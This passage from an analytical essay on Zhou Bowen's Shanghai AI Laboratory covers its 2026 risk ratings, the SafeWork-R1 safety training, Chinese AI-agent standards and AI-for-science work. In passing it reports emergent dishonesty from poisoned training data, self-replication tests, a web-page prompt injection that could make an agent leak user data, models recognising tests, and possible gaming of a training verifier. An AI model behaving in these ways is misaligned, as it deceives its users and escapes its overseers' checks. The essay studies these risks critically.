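They then averaged the rescaled scores, giving equal weight to general ability and to skills specific to the danger in question. On a set of mathematics competition problems, for example, the raw scores ran from 6.7 to 86.7, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 60.0 when it reasoned at length was rescaled to about 0.67. Including another model that scored 100 would have lowered Claude's rescaled score to 0.57. This is a reasonable way to rank models tested together, but it can't show whether models in general are becoming more capable from year to year, which anyone drawing the 45° line over time would need to know.

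### The February 2026 update

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* appeared in February 2026, with Zhou among its authors. It has no new tests of biological and chemical risks or of collusion, but updates the other five areas. The laboratory selected 13 models available by the end of January, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The overview and conclusions no longer sort models into zones, and the paper concludes only that current risks "are manageable", so it is hard to tell whether any model has moved from green to yellow since 2025.

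For cyber offence, the researchers put an AI agent in an isolated network and told it to break in and find a hidden string of text. Of the 32 tasks, 17 involve one machine with one known flaw. Seven involve several machines, usually with sound ones mixed in, so that the agent has to work out which to attack. In five more, it must take over one machine to reach the next. The last three put a firewall in front of the target. Each agent gets up to five attempts at a task, and its total score is

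$$0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D,$$

where the letters stand for its scores, from 0 to 1, on the four groups in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model, with 0.190. Claude solved 59% of the single-machine tasks but scored only 13% on the chained ones, and no agent completed the hardest chain.

According to the paper's text, no model got past a firewall, but its table credits Claude, GPT-5.2 and a Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.1, with one firewall task each. If the table is wrong, Claude's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, which would still put them first and second. A bigger limitation is that both models have since had much stronger successors, so the finding that autonomous attacks were a low risk applies to January 2026 and shouldn't reassure anyone now.

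The persuasion results look more worrying at first. Ten models each tried to change the opinion of the same AI "voter" in conversation. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao to 98.8% for Claude and Gemini, though any shift in the intended direction counted as success. In a second test, the models tried to manipulate the voter's decision, and success rates ranged from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for Doubao. Since Doubao came last in one test and first in the other, I would be wary of ranking the models by persuasiveness.

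 The high rates also reflect the listener. The authors blame a habit of compliance in models that developers have trained to please users.

They then trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people had responded to attempts to persuade them. The average shift in opinion fell by 62% in one model and 49% in the other, a gain in safety with no reported loss of capability on coding and science tests. However, the training does nothing to protect people from persuasive AI.

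The results on deception and loss of control were less reassuring. When as little as 1% of the training examples contained flawed medical answers, models became markedly more dishonest on unrelated questions, and cleaning the data helped only modestly. The laboratory reused its 2025 models to test self-replication, so the results can't show whether newer models are more dangerous.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* acknowledges that its testers may not have drawn out everything the models can do, and that in some areas nobody has measured how much a model would help a real person cause harm. Both gaps could make a model look safer than it is. Tsinghua University's entry for the paper says international AI safety institutions have adopted the work, but doesn't name any.

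### Training SafeWork-R1

The framework rates existing models, while SafeWork-R1 was the laboratory's attempt to produce one that followed the law. Its researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and first built three "verifiers", AI models that grade answers. The safety verifier has a category for unnecessary refusals, so a model can't get top marks by refusing everything. The value verifier checks whether an answer respects human values. The knowledge verifier penalizes lucky guesses by treating a correct answer as a bad example if the model gave it with low confidence.

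*SafeWork-R1* describes four stages of training. In the first, the model learned from examples of long chains of thought, many written by stronger models. The researchers discarded examples with wrong answers where a program could check them, and used a grading model to pick the best of the rest.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model $\pi$ writes several answers $y$ to a question $x$, each answer earns a reward $R$, and training depends on how far that reward is above or below the average:

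$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y')\right]$$

If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. People call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name fits mathematics, where a rule can check the result, but for safety and values the reward comes from the verifiers, which are trained models and can be wrong.

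The researchers trained general ability first, and then safety, values and general ability together. They chose this order because they had found that models tend to become less safe when they are later trained on complex tasks.

The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning. A model may spell out dangerous details in its reasoning even if it refuses in its final answer, so the researchers expected shorter reasoning to reveal fewer of them. In the fourth stage, the model learned to search the web and to state how confident it was in what it found.

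The laboratory also added a check that runs while the model is writing. At each step the model generates several continuations, and separate scoring models rate them for safety, values and knowledge. The system weights these ratings according to the request, giving safety the most weight if the request looks dangerous, and picks the continuation with the highest total. On the laboratory's own test set, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8.

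### Did safety and capability rise together?

| Measure (%) | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| General ability, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Harmless replies in multi-turn attacks | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| Wrong but confident answers in web search (lower is better) | 43 | 8 |

The main averages for safety and capability both rose. The reported safety gain of 46.54% appears to be relative to the base model's scores, since the average rose by 25.8 percentage points. The biggest improvement, from 38.2% to 90.5%, came on a test that pairs a picture and a question that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The model also accepted 99.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 91.2%, so it did not become safer by refusing more.

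The web-search results are the most persuasive. The laboratory's training raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 43% and sharply reduced its confident errors. Greater accuracy evidently does not bring better-judged confidence by itself. On the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the older GPT-4o (49% against 36%) but was also confidently wrong more often (46% against 28%).

Other results are weaker. The model's score for following precise instructions fell by 11.4 points, which the paper describes as "no significant drop", though most users would notice if a model ignored word limits or required formats more often. The laboratory's own safety verifier judged the attack tests. It had also supplied rewards during training, so the model could have learned to score well with it without becoming equally safe by other standards. The researchers read some of the conversations and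 found harmful content that the verifier had underrated.

The scores bear on Zhou's claim because they show that a developer raised average safety and average capability in the same model in one case. They don't show that safety training caused any of the gain in capability. Testing that would require a comparison with a copy that had received only the reasoning training. The order of the stages also suggests some tension between the two goals, since the researchers had to reinforce safety after capability training to stop the model from becoming less safe.

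The model also did not follow a 45° path. It gained 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in general ability, which gives an angle of about 73°, though an angle calculated from such different tests may not mean much. The authors nevertheless write that the model achieves the AI-45° law. They seem to count any path on which both scores rise.

### Is this "safe AI" or "AI made safe"?

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions whether SafeWork-R1 represents a new approach. People who want AI to be safe by design usually look for different architectures, or for methods that make a system easier to understand or give mathematical guarantees about its behaviour. SafeWork-R1 went through supervised training on chains of thought and then reinforcement learning, which "does not obviously differ fundamentally" from how leading companies train their models. The essay also describes most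 of the other SafeWork research, on subjects such as checking AI-written code and saving computing power, as less relevant to the major risks.

The laboratory's researchers answer that ordinary training on human preferences teaches a model which replies people like, while their training teaches it to reason about safety. They point to what they call safety "aha" moments. When a user sent a photograph of a stunt in a city and asked for snowboarding tips, the model gave the tips and then warned the user to make sure the place was safe and legal. The researchers also examined the internal state of a smaller version of the model and found that, at certain words, including "remember" and "avoid", it suddenly carried much more information about what a safe answer would be.

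The finding is only a correlation until somebody shows that suppressing these internal signals makes the model's answers more dangerous.

The essay's objection is largely right, and the choice of base model strengthens it. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B to follow instructions before the laboratory began work on it. Zhou's team therefore took a finished model and made it safer, which is close to the practice he criticises. Their method does more than a filter, because it changes how the model reasons, and a developer could use it before releasing a new model. But it is better evidence for improved safety training than for safety by construction.

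### The laboratory's own models

*SafeWork-R1* comes closest to plotting the laboratory's own progress, with a graph of safety against capability at successive points in the training of that one model, but it does not compare successive releases. Sun and colleagues' diagram of the path to safe AGI is conceptual, with no measurements. The 18 models selected for the 2025 report and the 13 for the 2026 update all came from other developers, so neither set of ratings covers the laboratory's Intern models. Outsiders can't use these publications to check whether safety has kept pace with capability in the models Zhou's teams release.

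It is also unclear whether the laboratory has ever delayed or withheld a model under its framework. The 2025 ratings put no model in the red zone, so they gave no developer a reason to stop.

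## Safety standards, international exchanges and AI for science, 2026

In March 2026, Zhou became chair of a group that works on mandatory national standards. These are harder for companies to ignore than the laboratory's ratings of their models, which are only advisory.

### TC260 and its working group on AI safety

The TC260 committee prepares China's national cybersecurity standards. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 and had over 80 in progress, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Standards turn general duties into requirements that testers can check. For example, a law might require a chatbot company to protect its users' data, and a standard could then specify how the company must encrypt and delete conversations.

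TC260 announced its working group on AI safety, WG9, on 20 March. English accounts call it a group on either "AI safety" or "AI security". Its job is to survey existing standards, propose a structure for future ones and draft them. *AI Safety in China #26* (Concordia AI, 2026) explains that the committee had previously left most of this work to a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing. Concordia, which wrote the risk framework with Zhou's laboratory, expects the new group to speed up the work.

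The vice-chairs come from four public bodies. CNCERT is the national emergency team for cyberattacks, and CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry that runs its own AI safety tests. The other two are the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Apart from CAICT, these bodies deal mainly with attackers, crime and insecure software, so the security side of *anquan* is well represented among the vice-chairs.

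WG9 first met in Zhuhai on 31 March, when it had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. The members discussed five standards already under development and eight proposals for new ones, including, according to SESEC's agenda, one for large models used in government. The second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, was much bigger. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), it drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations and covered 16 draft national standards.

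The best guide to the subjects of these drafts is a list of priorities that TC260 published on 4 April:

- sorting AI applications by how much security they need
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- chatbots that imitate people
- AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Zhou had asked the group at the Zhuhai meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The six priorities do not explicitly include deception, self-replication or help with biological weapons, though work on agents could cover some of these risks. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February, so WG9 could draw on tests from at least one vice-chair's institution.

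### What the standards can do, and what the chair can do

Chinese standards labelled GB are mandatory. Recommended standards (GB/T) are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, and guidance documents (GB/Z) are weaker still. Two of the projects introduced in Zhuhai are for mandatory standards, which makes them the most important items on WG9's agenda.

One draft standard sets basic security requirements for AI agents. The subject had become urgent because OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread very quickly in China early in the year. In March, CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in a web page could make OpenClaw leak its user's data. The draft covers an agent's identity, its access to other software, and the logs it keeps. It also calls for human intervention in high-risk operations and for an emergency shutdown. For instance, an agent that manages someone's savings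 might be allowed to check the balance but have to ask before moving the money.

SESEC reports objections that the draft doesn't clearly define an agent, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection matters most, because without a clear definition a company can't tell whether it must comply.

The other mandatory project covers chatbots that imitate people, including those that users treat as companions. Participants argued over how to prevent users from relying too much on these chatbots, how to protect children, and how to let users delete the information a chatbot has saved. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued rules for such services in April, and the drafters now have to revise the standard to match.

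The agent standard also suggests that a chair decides little alone. The CAC proposed the standard and is in charge of it. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that China's standardisation administration put it on the national plan in July. China Mobile is leading the drafting with CNCERT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Zhou can influence which subjects WG9 takes up, which experts it hears and how it settles disputes over wording, but published accounts of the group don't describe him as having the power to approve or enforce a standard.

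Neither mandatory standard was in force by the end of July. WG9's leaders expected approval of the chatbot standard in April 2027. The July decision on the agent standard only started the formal project, although regulators want to eventually use the standard to decide which agents may be sold. Eight national guidance documents on how agents identify and communicate with one another came out in June. The electronics institute led that work, and 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) does not connect it with WG9. It is therefore too early to judge Zhou's chairmanship by its results.

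### Working with other countries

Zhou also told the Zhuhai meeting that WG9 should explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. He has some of the contacts this would need. He is one of 14 members of the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which grew out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. Its lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Concordia's Oskar Galeev. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including four of Zhou's colleagues, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

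Contributors took part as individuals, so Zhou's participation does not commit his laboratory or China to anything. The report is about research, and its writers say it is not a policy document. They want more work on testing models, building them safely, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. One problem they consider urgent is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

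A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, making its identity traceable, keeping records, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The principles overlap heavily with the Chinese draft standard, which WG9 had discussed seven weeks before the Singapore meeting. Experts in different political systems seem to be reaching similar technical answers, at least about agents.

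The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and CAICT. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner for dialogue but, unlike a mandatory standard, can't bind Chinese companies.

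In August, TIME named Zhou one of the 100 most influential people in AI. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in TIME's *Zhou Bowen*, that China and the United States do not need identical governance systems if they share testing methods and promptly report incidents to each other. He also called safety part of the infrastructure that lets innovation move from demonstrations into the real world.

Sharing test methods is easier than agreeing on which score should stop a release. Two countries can run the same test on the same model, compare the scores, and still disagree about that threshold. Agreed tests would also give the AI-45° law some of the common scales it lacks. But not every test can be shared safely, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build one.

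TIME linked Zhou's work to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about runaway models. A prompt report of such an incident could help a Chinese laboratory find the same weakness in its own systems, but it would also show a rival where the reporting company was vulnerable. Casper and Mindermann add that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, so information will not be enough without stronger incentives to act on it.

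### Zhou at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference

In July 2026, two years after he introduced the law at the same conference, Zhou explained it with a new comparison. He told 范 and 江 that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. A climber has to make sure each step is secure, he said, and it would be wrong either to ignore danger to reach the summit or to stand still for the sake of safety.

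The image of a climber improves on the graph. Firm footing helps a climber go higher, whereas in a tug-of-war one side gains only what the other loses. The image also makes safety a condition of every step, which fits Zhou's demand to put safety first better than a line with limits on both sides does. But it helps no more with measurement than the graph did.

Zhou distinguished two dangers. The first is AI's use as a tool, which can attack computer networks or repair the flaws that attackers use, so the result depends largely on who has it. The second is that AI may become dangerous as a thinking agent in its own right. Zhou compared such an AI to a tiger cub that is charming when small but may turn on its owner when grown, a comparison the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had made at the conference a year earlier. The two dangers need different remedies, because checking customers' identities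 can keep a cyberattack tool from criminals but does nothing about a model that pursues aims of its own.

Zhou made his most practical statement when he summed up the main forum's discussion at its close on 17 July. According to 界面新闻's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026), he said that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over authority faster than they become able to verify AI. A bank could follow this rule today without drawing a 45° line. It might let an agent prepare payments while a clerk checks each one, and let the agent send them alone only after the bank has shown that it can reliably catch the wrong ones. The bank would still have to decide how many missed errors to tolerate.

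### How to read his praise of Chinese governance

Zhou also said that China was playing a growing part in governing AI. He gave 范 and 江 three reasons: China leads across the field, from talent and computing power to models and applications; its leaders have kept to the policy of coordinating development and safety, while American parties reverse each other's policies and European countries disagree; and its proposals combine theory with practice. He told 黄 that when China is absent from international discussions, people often feel no real progress is possible.

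According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and a prominent person who makes statements like these may be repeating a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have considerable freedom, and what they choose to discuss is some evidence of what they think. The piece argues that Chinese talk of AI risk is probably not a show for foreigners, because most of it is in Chinese and for Chinese audiences.

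By this test, Zhou's praise is weak evidence of his private opinion. He runs a state-backed laboratory, he was praising an official policy, and Xi Jinping had given the keynote at the conference. Somebody in his position would probably have said much the same whether or not he believed it. The claim that China leads across the board is also too strong, since American models came first and second in his own laboratory's February tests of cyber offence.

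Zhou's criticisms are better evidence of his convictions than praise for the government would be. No official slogan required him to propose a 45° line in 2024, or to complain in the internet regulator's own magazine that companies add safety too late. The complaint was hardly dissent, since the magazine evidently found it acceptable, but he has repeated it for two years and assigned staff to work on the problem.

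### "Research is the next coding"

Zhou spent much of 2026 arguing for AGI for Science (AGI4S), the laboratory's programme to advance general AI and scientific research together. He did so again on 12 September at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. The latest reports to give his post, including *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* (江庆龄, 2026), cover that speech and still list him as director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

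In *“AGI4S六问”之再思考*, the text of the speech, Zhou (2026) argued that AI and science should benefit each other. AI would help scientists form and test hypotheses, and research would give AI longer and harder problems to learn from than programming does. His slogan for this is "research is the next coding". The more usual phrase, "AI for science", describes AI as a tool that specialists bring to scientists.

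The argument is about feedback. A computer can run a model's program within seconds and return any errors, and the model can try again thousands of times. An experiment may take months and usually fails. Journals publish the successes, so a model trained on papers has few failures to learn from. Expert judgement can also mislead. Zhou mentioned papers that one AI conference rejected and the next conference named the best of the year. He wants laboratories to record every action, result, mistake and correction as training material, an idea he calls "the environment is the data". Frontis had made a similar case for its simulated workplaces nine months earlier.

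To show how far research lags behind coding, Zhou compares a success rate of about 88% in coding with one of about 3% in end-to-end research, where a system has to carry a project from the question to the result. He says the coding rate rose from about 5% while the research rate hardly moved in 18 months. These figures are less reliable than they look.

Reports differ even on what the coding figure measures. 黄 describes it as the share of AI-written code that is usable and dates the 5% to a year and a half earlier. 龙 and 王 (2026), in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, describe it as success on programming tasks and say the whole rise happened within the past year. None of these reports names the test. It does not seem to be SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software repairs, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 49% on it in October 2024.

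The 3% has a clearer origin. 谢 (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*, attributes it to a benchmark from the Allen Institute called "N2N". This may be a mishearing of "end-to-end", since the institute has a test called E2E-Bench. Whatever its source, a score for whole projects can be very low even when a system does most of the work well. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing all ten is

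$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or about 3%. A fair comparison would set this beside the success rate for building a whole software product, which could also be far below 88%.

Zhou has other evidence that research is harder. On an evaluation the laboratory designed with 100 scientists from ten fields, most of the best models scored no more than 50 points. Zhou told 黄 that in a study called NatureBench, the best model could not reproduce the results of a *Nature*-level paper even with all the references and data. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, a set of slides by 徐 from the same laboratory, describes weaknesses at every stage, including impractical ideas and wrong actions in experiments. These results support Zhou's general point better than the 3% does, though his laboratory has an interest in showing that science needs the kind of system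 it builds.

### What the AI proofs of autumn 2026 add

In September Zhou told the forum that 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, and Zhou noted that the institute had not yet confirmed the result. He compared the 88 hours with almost 200 years of human thought. This overstates the agents' efficiency a little, because together they worked 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

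In October and November, AI proved more long-open results in mathematics and computer science, several of them in a form that a computer can check line by line. These proofs are evidence against reading the 3% to mean that AI could not do original research, but they fit Zhou's account of feedback very well. In mathematics, as in programming, software can reject a faulty step at once, and an AI system can then try another. The proofs do not show that AI can choose a useful experiment, handle a contaminated sample or wait six months for a result.

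AI has made some progress outside mathematics. At the July forum where Zhou gave his figures, Wu Nengyou of the Laoshan Laboratory said that AI had found a testable formula that solved a decades-old problem in ocean science, but that it still could not judge which hypotheses were worth pursuing. Zhou expects AI to need two or three more leaps in ability before it can help properly with frontier research.

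### The Duanyan platform

The laboratory addresses slow feedback with Intern Duanyan (书生·端砚), a platform that Zhou launched in July. A *duanyan* is a prized kind of stone for grinding ink. The platform suggests hypotheses, tests them in simulation, sends the promising ones to real laboratory equipment and returns the results to the model. 谢 reports that the platform's design separates stored knowledge from reasoning so that it can draw on different kinds of expertise as a task requires.

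In the best-documented example, Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua University used it to improve a protein. After two rounds, the group had a combination of mutations that performed 77% better than the best result previously reported in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein. The important mutations were in a part of the protein that scientists had thought did not affect its function. This is more impressive than a high exam score because the group tested a physical product. However, it is one success chosen for a launch, and Xie gives no count of failed attempts.

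In September, Zhou gave the example of a project with Wuhan University on making chemicals with electricity, a field with nearly two million possible combinations of process conditions. He said the platform had cut development time to one or two years, from between five and ten. He had launched Duanyan less than two months earlier, so that figure must include work on the earlier, 2025 version or be partly a forecast.

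Duanyan also tests Zhou's views on safety in practice. The safeguards Xie describes record the whole process, have several agents check each other's results, and protect confidential data. They should make the science more reliable, but none of them would stop a user from pursuing a dangerous experiment. In 2025 the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks, and that finding is more pressing now that Duanyan connects models to real equipment. Under Zhou's rule about delegation, the months it can take to verify experimental results are a reason to give AI authority over experiments more slowly than over code.
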